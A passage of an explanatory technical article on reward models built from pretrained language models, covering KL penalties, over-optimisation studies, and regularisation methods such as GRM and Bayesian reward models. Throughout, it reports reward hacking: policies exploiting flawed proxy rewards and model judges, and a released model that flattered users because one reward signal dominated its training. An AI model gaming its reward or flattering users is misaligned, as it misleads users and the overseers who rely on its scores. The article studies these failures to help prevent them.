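# Keeping a reward model close to a language model prior, and what that costs

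## How a reward model is built from a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number rating the answer's quality. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A second model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

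Developers almost always build a reward model from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. This base model assigns a probability to every possible answer before anyone has expressed a preference, and those probabilities can affect the reward in several ways. Some are deliberate, as when researchers keep a reward model close to its base model in the hope of making the reward harder to exploit. The reward may then favor predictable text, whether or not it is better.

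### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of a model that continues "The color of the sky" by picking "is", adding it to the text, and then picking "blue" given the longer text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to a prompt x. This distribution, written π_ref(y|x), is the language model prior.

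Suppose someone asks what colour the sky is, and a base model gives the five tokens of "The sky is blue." the following probabilities (the numbers are invented).

| Token | The | sky | is | blue | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Natural logarithm | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −0.22 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.144, and its logarithm is −1.94. Dividing by five gives a log-likelihood per token of −0.39. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that number, or 1.47, so the average uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among 1.47 equally likely tokens.

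If "black" replaces "blue" with a probability of 0.005 and the other probabilities stay the same, the log-likelihood per token drops to −1.31 and the perplexity rises to 3.70. At midnight, though, "black" is the right answer. Typicality measures how predictable a text is to a base model, so a correct text can be less typical than an incorrect one.

Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its length matters because each extra token lowers the total, making long answers improbable simply for being long. Studies that use the total therefore measure something different from studies that use the per-token average.

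### From preference pairs to a score

The result of a game of Go, a win or a loss, can serve as the reward. Most language tasks have no such result, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, so developers have to construct a reward from data, usually preference pairs. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. An annotator picks an answer explaining that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones over an answer that trails off into "it's basically just physics".

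To turn such choices into scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss to minimise is

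−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70, so the training step changes the scores much more. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

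Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It gives each answer a single score for all judges, but judges disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The loss also has no term for truth or originality. The reward model can learn to score any trait, including typicality, that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones in the data.

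Converting a language model into a reward model requires replacing only its last layer, the word-prediction head. This layer takes the network's internal state (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) and produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard replacement as a linear layer with a single output, which takes the internal state at the last token of the answer. For an internal state of 4,096 numbers, the new head has 4,097 parameters. The layers beneath it, which often have billions of parameters, come from pretraining. Developers then usually train on the preference data for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. So although the finished reward model no longer outputs word probabilities, its ability to tell one text from another comes largely from the base model.

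People use model judges for similar purposes to reward models, but a judge is a language model that keeps its word-prediction head. Someone prompts it with grading instructions and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict. It doesn't need to be trained on preferences. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward modelling. Developers often use judges to label the pairs from which a reward model learns. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

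### The KL penalty and its solution

Korbak and colleagues show that training a policy to score as high as it can on a reward model goes wrong even in theory. If one answer has the highest reward, the best possible policy gives that answer all its probability and never writes anything else. This is mode collapse, and a perfect reward would not prevent it. They concede that a user may want only the single best output for a translation or a summary, though a collapsed model can no longer express uncertainty.

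The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over answers that the policy π writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same answers. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the policy favours answers that the reference model makes improbable. The weight β sets the price. In practice, Lambert notes, the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, one that has already learned from example answers, and not the raw base model.

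This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log π − log π_ref − r/β. The last two terms combine into −log[π_ref·exp(r/β)]. The expression inside the bracket is almost a probability distribution, and dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z(x), makes it one. What remains to minimise is the divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

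π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

In a version of the sky example with only two answers, the prior makes "blue" a hundred times more probable than "black", and the reward model scores "black" one point higher because it is midnight. Under the formula, the best policy answers "black" only 2.6% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and more than 99% at β = 0.1. In general, an answer that the prior makes k times less probable needs β·ln k of extra reward to become equally probable under the policy. If the two answers have equal rewards, the policy keeps the prior's hundred-to-one ratio, so the penalty preserves the prior's preference for typical answers without adding to it.

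Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The language model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated distribution. Training with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, a way to approximate that posterior. On this view, the penalty is essential to the method rather than a patch on reinforcement learning. As support, they cite methods that minimise a divergence without any reinforcement learning and get comparable results.

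The Bayesian interpretation is illuminating, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training. The analogy is also imperfect because a Bayesian prior should express how plausible it is that an answer is good, while a base model's probabilities express how likely a text is to occur. The two overlap, since people write sense more often than nonsense, but they are not mathematically guaranteed to match.

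### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provided the classic evidence, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that a learned reward becomes unreliable when a policy is optimised against it too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all built on the GPT-3 architecture with a scoring head. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results against the gold model.

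The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too, for a while, and then fell. This is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) when the policy wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best one (best-of-n sampling), and
- d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning,

with constants a and b that depended on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and goes downhill from there. Gao and colleagues proposed that formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then held up in a test at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance.

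They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then produce longer and longer answers.

The KL penalty did surprisingly little to prevent this. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was no better. In effect, the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their gold standard was also itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Still, the result was an early and influential sign that limiting how far the policy moves does not correct a faulty reward.

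Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 base models, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that a proxy could deliver grew with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on how much preference data the reward model is trained on, and adding data alone increases it only slowly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a larger proxy also helps, but that each one generally needs an extensively pretrained language model to start from.

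The problem also occurs in released models. In 2025 OpenAI released a model that flattered its users, after one reward signal outweighed the main ones during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new model, but expert testers said it "felt off".

### Anchoring the policy and anchoring the reward model

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a language model, but it does not correct errors in the reward model's scores. How much protection it gives depends on the size of the worst errors, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* develops this argument in terms of the tails of the error distribution. In the closed-form solution with β at 0.05, an answer a billion times less probable than an ordinary one under the prior needs only about one extra point of reward to become equally probable. If the reward model mistakenly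 scores a strange string a few points too high, the prior will not stop the policy from producing it.

Some kinds of training also now do less to keep the policy close to the model it started from. Lambert's textbook still describes the KL penalty as standard in RLHF as of 2026, but *Lecture 10* of his course reports that recent recipes for AI agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop it altogether. Many of these recipes take their reward from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Open-ended writing and advice have no such checks, so training on them still relies on a learned reward.

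From here on, "anchoring" means keeping the reward model itself close to the language model prior in its weights, internal representations or scores. Four methods can do this.

A reward model most often stays close to a language model because it starts from that model's weights. It inherits the language model's representations, and one pass over the preference data may leave much of them in place, whether or not anyone intends this. According to Lambert, most reward models are trained with no restraint beyond the standard preference loss.

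A developer can add a training penalty, with weight λ, that grows as the reward model loses the base model's language ability while learning to score.

Scores can also come directly from probabilities. A developer may add an answer's log-likelihood to its reward, with a typicality weight α. Alternatively, the developer may omit the scoring head and compute an implicit reward from the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities for the same answer. This implicit reward is the closed form solved for r. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it is also subject to over-optimisation.

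Preference labels are the least visible link between a reward model and the language model prior. If the people or model judges who compare answers prefer the more familiar text when two answers are equally good, the reward model will learn this typicality bias from their labels, even when its training code doesn't refer to a base model.

A language model's prior is learned from human writing and carries real information about good text, so it can help a reward model. Policies that have degenerated tend to switch languages mid-sentence or fill their answers with special characters, and a base model correctly gives most such text a low probability. But the prior can also mislead a reward model. The same base model makes "The sky is black" a hundred times less probable than "The sky is blue", even at midnight, unless the prompt mentions the time.

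## Training a reward model without losing its language ability

The best argument for anchoring a reward model is that developers usually initialize its new scoring head with random weights. Its scores are therefore meaningless early in training, but the resulting updates still change all the layers beneath the head and can damage the useful knowledge about text they already hold.

### What a random head does to pretrained features

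*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses image classifiers to explain why this does harm. It compares full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the new head. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on images that resembled the training images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images that did not (59% against 66%).

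A toy network illustrates the mechanism. Suppose it computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ from two inputs, and the head multiplies the result by v. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the head only has to learn v = 1. Training starts at v = 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Linear probing raises v to 1, and the network then gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together and stops once their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Training on these data doesn't change b₂, which stays at 1. The fine-tuned network fits its training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of the correct 1.

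Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Training changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, so the features in all other directions no longer match the head. Stopping early does not help, because the fine-tuned network never matches linear probing on unfamiliar data at any point during training. Training the head alone first and then the whole network did help, beating ordinary fine-tuning by 10 percentage points on unfamiliar images. The argument depends on good pretrained features and a large gap between training and test data. Fine-tuning could do better when the features were poorer or the gap was small.

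Reward models face such a gap by design, since a policy in training keeps producing answers that the preference data lack.

### Two heads on shared hidden states

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied this idea to reward models. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the word-prediction head and puts the scoring head next to it. Both heads read the same hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. The scoring head learns from preference pairs as usual. The word-prediction head goes on training on text, so a change to the hidden states that ruins text prediction now raises the loss:

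L_total = (1 − λ)·L_reward + λ·L_reg.

The weight λ is 0.01 by default and 0.001 when the scoring head is a single linear layer. Yang and colleagues tried three formulas for the text-generation term L_reg. Below, π_LM stands for the probabilities from the retained word-prediction head, y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one.

- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning): −log σ(β·log π_LM(y_c|x)), which makes the chosen answer more probable.
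- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation, a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model): −log σ(β·log[π_LM(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β·log[π_LM(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)]), which makes the chosen answer gain probability relative to the rejected one.
- **DPO without a reference**: the same formula without π_ref, which saves the memory that a second model would take up.

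With β at 0.1, a chosen answer whose total log-probability is −100 has an SFT loss of about 10, a tenth of the ordinary language-modelling loss. So the SFT version adds light language-model training on the preferred answers to the preference training. It was the most stable of the three and became the default.

Only the DPO formula includes the base model. GRM protects the hidden states and whatever else they encode, including any values the base model picked up in pretraining. It does not directly reward typical text, because none of the formulas adds an answer's likelihood to its score.

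Yang and colleagues derive these terms by imagining an adversary. The reward model should fit the labels and also leave as little as possible for a policy to gain by optimising against it:

minimise L_reward + γ·max over π of {E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)}.

The best policy for the inner problem is the π* of KL-penalised training, and it attains the value β·log Z(x). Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z for every answer, so we can compute log Z from any set of answers. Yang and colleagues use the chosen answers and set the free constant in the scores so that the scores of these answers average zero. The adversary's gain is then the average of −β·(log π*(y_c|x) − log π_ref(y_c|x)). Reducing it makes the chosen answers more probable under π*, so this term is an SFT loss. Substituting the formula for r into L_reward gives the DPO loss.

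The last step is looser because GRM replaces π*, which the reward fully determines, with a separate word-prediction head that shares only the hidden states. The derivation therefore motivates the method but guarantees nothing about it. A variant closer to the mathematics raises the scores of the chosen answers and needs no language head. It brought no overall improvement with 40,000 training pairs and a slight one with 400,000. The shared hidden states seem to explain GRM's benefit better than the adversarial argument does.

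### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

The main experiments trained reward models on preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection, starting from an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They measured in-distribution accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, and out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgements from MT-Bench. Only the head of the "frozen" model in the table was trained.

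| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Plain | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
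| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The distortion that Kumar and colleagues described occurs, but it is modest. With 8,000 pairs, freezing the features beats training them by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and makes no difference on MT-Bench. From 40,000 pairs on, the plain model does better on both, so training the features helps when there is enough data. GRM also trains them, and it outperforms the plain model. With 40,000 pairs, it is more accurate on both unfamiliar test sets than the plain model is with ten times as many.

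GRM also improved results with a larger base model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GRM with a linear head raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the default version of GRM on Gemma did no better than the plain model with 400,000 pairs (65.2 against 65.3) and worse with 40,000 (61.5 against 64.8), although the linear version improved in both cases. Setting the penalty weight λ to 0.1 also gave lower out-of-distribution accuracy than smaller positive values did.

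Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so even the plain model was kept partly close to the original. But GRM also helped when Yang and colleagues trained every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base and data.

### Training a policy against the regularised reward

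A reward model can be accurate on fixed pairs of responses and still fail once a policy optimises against it. Yang and colleagues tested this using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, labelled 20,000 pairs, and the proxy reward models learned from those labels.

In best-of-n sampling they went up to n = 405, a divergence of about 5 by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, the answers GRM picked reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those the plain proxy picked. They then trained a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and set the KL penalty to zero so that only the quality of the reward model could prevent over-optimisation. Under the other reward models, the gold score soon started to fall while the proxy score rose, whereas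 both scores rose under GRM.

When asked how to get a kite into the air, the policy trained on the plain reward model described the conversation and advised the user to do some research. The policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models repeated a few nonsense words. The GRM policy and the policy trained on the ensemble's average score both gave instructions. GPT-4o also compared the GRM policy with the plain reward model's policy on 100 prompts. The GRM policy won 68% of the time and lost 27% with Gemma reward models, and won 73% and lost 21% with Mistral ones.

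Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Most of the proxies then over-optimised more severely, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. This robustness matters in practice because they report that 20 to 30% of human preference labels are noise. Random flips are a mild kind of noise, though, and this test does not cover systematic errors, such as those that would arise if raters consistently favoured familiar wording.

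The gold model was built on Mistral 7B Instruct, the same family as the larger proxies, so a proxy that keeps more of Mistral's features may agree with it partly for that reason. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the Gemma proxies improved too. But if the gold model undervalues unusual good answers, a proxy that also undervalues them won't score lower for it.

### Is it the language model prior or just regularisation?

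GRM could work because a base model's knowledge of language makes rewards more reliable. It could also work because it reduces overfitting to small preference datasets, which many kinds of regularization would do.

In one variant of GRM, Yang and colleagues trained the word-prediction head on ordinary web pages, scientific papers and books instead of the preferred answers. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as the standard GRM. With 40,000, it achieved nearly all of GRM's gain on MT-Bench but only half of it on HHH-Alignment. Preserving general language ability therefore helps, but some of GRM's gain seems to come from extra training on the answers people chose, which provides preference information rather than preserving the prior.

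A method with no language-modelling term has since done better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) convert the hidden state into a list of non-negative factors, θ, most of which are near zero. A second non-negative list, Φ, holds one weight per factor, shared across the whole dataset. The reward, θᵀΦ, is the sum of each factor times its weight. Both lists are random variables, so the model can represent its uncertainty. The "prior" here is a Gamma distribution that pulls factors and weights towards zero, and is unrelated to the probability of text.

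These are the accuracies with 40,000 pairs and the same Gemma base:

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, word head trained on pretraining text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 |
| Bayesian non-negative model built on GRM | 74.1 | 82.4 | 75.1 |

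In the last two rows, adding GRM's text-generation loss to the sparse factors brings no improvement. The base model also matters. With the newer Gemma 2 and 40,000 pairs, GRM's advantage over a plain reward model on HHH-Alignment shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.3. The older methods' figures in these columns match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, so Duan and colleagues probably carried them over. If so, differences in training could account for part of the gap.

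Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a policy trained with a larger version of the Bayesian reward model and the other from the Llama model that policy started from. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time and the original model's 31%. This supports using the Bayesian model as a training signal, but the comparison did not include a GRM policy.

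On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the answers, GRM scored 57.1 overall in Duan and colleagues' comparison, and the plain model scored 57.3. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, GRM got 32.0% right and the plain model 33.6%, when guessing would give 50%. Preserving language ability did not reduce the reward model's bias towards longer, better-formatted answers. The Bayesian model scored 60.4 overall, and the correlation between its scores and answer length on the hard pairs was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the plain model.

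In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose an even simpler restraint, which doesn't refer to language. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds λ times the square of the batch's average score to the loss. With a linear scoring head, the score is the length of the head's weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The researchers find that the head's length barely changes in training. The preference loss therefore pushes hidden states apart, and their lengths spread out unevenly, especially on unseen data.

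Hong and colleagues say that this holds back answers with extreme scores. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because the derivative of a squared average is the same for every answer in the batch, including outliers. They still measured a much narrower spread of hidden-state lengths, and better agreement with a gold model on new prompts and on answers from new language models.

Hong and colleagues' headline gain of more than 5% on RM-Bench applies only to the hard pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 47.8% to 52.1% or 55.7%, depending on λ, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0% or 81.9%. The overall score stayed at about 70. The trade may still be worthwhile, because they cite evidence that accuracy on the hard pairs better predicts how a trained policy will perform. A policy trained on the regularised reward wrote answers about 40% shorter than one trained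 on a plain reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected comparison by a model judge, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy, which is the reported 7% gain in relative terms.

Ensembles restrain the reward by combining several models, using their average score, their lowest score or a penalty for disagreement. They improved accuracy fairly consistently in Yang and colleagues' tests, and with 400,000 pairs the average of three models scored slightly higher than GRM on MT-Bench (73.7 against 73.4). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which policies still exploited flaws that all members of the ensemble shared. Members built from the same base model are likely to share such flaws.

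*WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into a single network, which takes less compute than running them all. The models must share a pretrained starting point, because otherwise the averaged weights would generally be useless. WARM is therefore also a form of anchoring, although its training loss has no term for language ability.

The evidence suggests that GRM is a good regulariser for small datasets and weak base models, but does not indicate that language ability is the only thing worth preserving. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, had mixed effects on accuracy and performed badly under PPO. All of these methods start from pretrained weights, so the comparisons test the value of an extra penalty. They do not show how much reward models depend on the prior they start from.

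### Keeping the word-prediction head for scoring

A developer can also avoid the random head by using a generative reward model, which evaluates answers through the word-prediction head. For instance, the score can be the probability that the next word is "Yes" after a prompt asking whether an answer is good. Some versions write out their reasoning first. Developers train these models to evaluate answers, whereas an ordinary model judge may only be prompted to do so.

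Using a generative judge removes the source of distortion that Kumar and colleagues identified, but it has not proved clearly more accurate. In the RewardBench results that Duan and colleagues collected, a generative judge with 70 billion parameters scored 92.7 and one with 12 billion scored 90.3, while an 8-billion-parameter model with a scoring head scored 93.1. The models differ in training data as well as size, so these results don't show which design is better.

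Keeping the head does not prevent over-optimisation either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on school mathematics problems, using a prompted language model with access to the correct answers as the judge. The policy still learned to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed.

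### When a KL penalty on the policy is too weak

How well a KL penalty protects the policy depends on the reward model's worst errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main factor is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that, among answers from the reference model, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability falls slowly as errors grow. The chance of an error above one million is one in a trillion. If a policy produces such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model, its average reward rises by more than 1,000, while its KL divergence is only about 0.02. The true quality of its answers hardly changes, since 99.9% of them come from the old distribution. If the policy instead produces errors above one billion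 once in 100,000 answers, its average reward rises by more than 10,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Even rarer answers with larger errors can increase the reward further while reducing the divergence, so no fixed β can rule this out.

Now suppose the errors are light-tailed, with a chance e^(−t) of exceeding t. The one-in-a-trillion answers have errors of about 28, and the same policy gains only about 0.03. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimising under a KL penalty improves true quality.

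Catastrophic Goodhart searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. The paper is therefore a warning about what future rewards might allow, and it doesn't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. It does strengthen the case for working on the reward model itself. It is still unclear whether GRM makes the worst errors smaller, because Yang and colleagues measured average gold scores, which can improve without any change in the extreme tail.

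Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy makes a big difference to the reward. Their gradient regularisation maximises

E[R] − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's expected reward and ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The penalty steers training towards flat regions. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, with learned rewards, rule-based rewards and model judges, so staying close to a language model is not the only protection available during policy training.

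The supporting theory assumes that answers close in meaning have similar true quality and that the policy acts in a continuous space. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not meet the second assumption, and that a reward can be flat and still wrong. For example, a reward with a broad preference for familiar phrasing would give many small rewordings the same undeserved bonus.

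### Good answers that nobody sampled

Some methods make a reward safer by relying on it less for answers its training data did not cover. Dai and colleagues (2025) do this explicitly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They estimate the next-token distribution of the answers in the reward model's training data, and count an answer as unsupported if it contains tokens that are too improbable under this distribution. During policy training, they lower the estimated value of unsupported answers and leave the other values unchanged.

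The rule protects against unreliable reward model scores for unfamiliar answers, but it applies to good and bad answers alike. Suppose that "black" follows "The sky is" once in 200 times in the training data, and that the cut-off is 1%. At midnight, "black" is correct but gets a low value, however high the reward model scores it. With a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make up for a low prior probability. The loss of good answers also tends to persist, because people can't label answers the policy has stopped writing unless developers deliberately add them to the preference data.

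Ono and colleagues trust an answer's score less when a small change to the reward model would reverse the score's effect on training. In most of their tests, this did better than Dai and colleagues' method. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Ono and colleagues calculate the distance Δ that the scoring head's weights would have to move to flip the advantage's sign. They then multiply the answer's update by 1 − ε/Δ, where a larger ε makes the method more cautious.

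For a linear head, Δ is the length of the weight vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between that vector and the difference between the answer's hidden state and the group's average. With a weight vector of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the update for an answer with a cosine of 0.5 is multiplied by 0.8. At a cosine of 0.08, the multiplier is −0.25, so training makes a high-scoring answer less probable. An excellent answer that also differs from the others in language, format and method might well have a cosine this low, because most of what sets it apart lies in directions that don't affect the head's score.

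How often that happens is unknown, because none of these studies measured how its method treats rare but good answers. HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench measure agreement with labels on pairs from new sources. The best-of-n and PPO experiments measure agreement with a gold model, and the win rates measure how judges rate the answers a policy usually writes. A policy could do well on all of them even if it no longer wrote any rare but good answers.

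Hong and colleagues come nearest to measuring the downside of anchoring, by testing reward models on answers from language models that had contributed nothing to the training data. On new prompts, the plain reward model's rank agreement with the gold model (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.705 for answers from familiar models and 0.587 for answers from unfamiliar ones. Reward models evidently rank unfamiliar styles less reliably, but an answer from a different chatbot may still be highly predictable text. A direct test would need to compare anchored and plain reward models on pairs in which the better answer has the lower log-likelihood per token, with length and formatting held equal.

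## Using the language model's own probabilities as the reward

GRM keeps the word-prediction head only to protect the features that a separate scoring head uses. A developer can instead drop the scoring head and compute the reward directly from the word probabilities. This ties the reward to the language model more tightly than any other method does, but the choice of probability matters a great deal.

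### Three scores for the same two answers

Suppose someone asks at midnight what colour the sky is. The base model from the earlier example gives "The sky is blue." a probability of 0.144 and "The sky is black." a probability of 0.00144. A developer then tunes the model on preference pairs collected at night. The probability of the token "blue" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, that of "black" rises from 0.005 to 0.05, and the other tokens in the two answers keep their probabilities. The developer also shows the base model each answer, mentions the time, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of "Yes". The numbers are invented.

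| Score | "The sky is blue." | "The sky is black." |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, base model | −1.94 | −6.54 |
| Log-likelihood, tuned model | −2.63 | −4.24 |
| Log-ratio, tuned to base | −0.69 | +2.30 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The base model's log-likelihood pays for typical text directly, so "blue" wins by 4.6, the logarithm of a hundred.

The log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation. It is higher for "black" than for "blue", even though the tuned model still makes "blue" five times more probable, because subtracting the base model's log-likelihood leaves only what tuning changed. If the preference labels favoured familiar wording, that bias is part of the change and stays in the reward. Researchers can compute log-ratios for any tuned model if they have its reference model, and some have used them to compare the values of Llama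 and Gemma models.

The probability of "Yes" depends on how predictable the verdict is, rather than the answer. An unusual answer can therefore score well if the model classifies it as correct, although improbable wording can also lead to a wrong verdict.

### The endogenous reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call the endogenous reward. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each token is an action.

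Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an expert can expect after writing token a in context s. The theory assumes that experts choose tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so better tokens are more common but not certain. Fitting Q to the text means maximising, summed over all its tokens,

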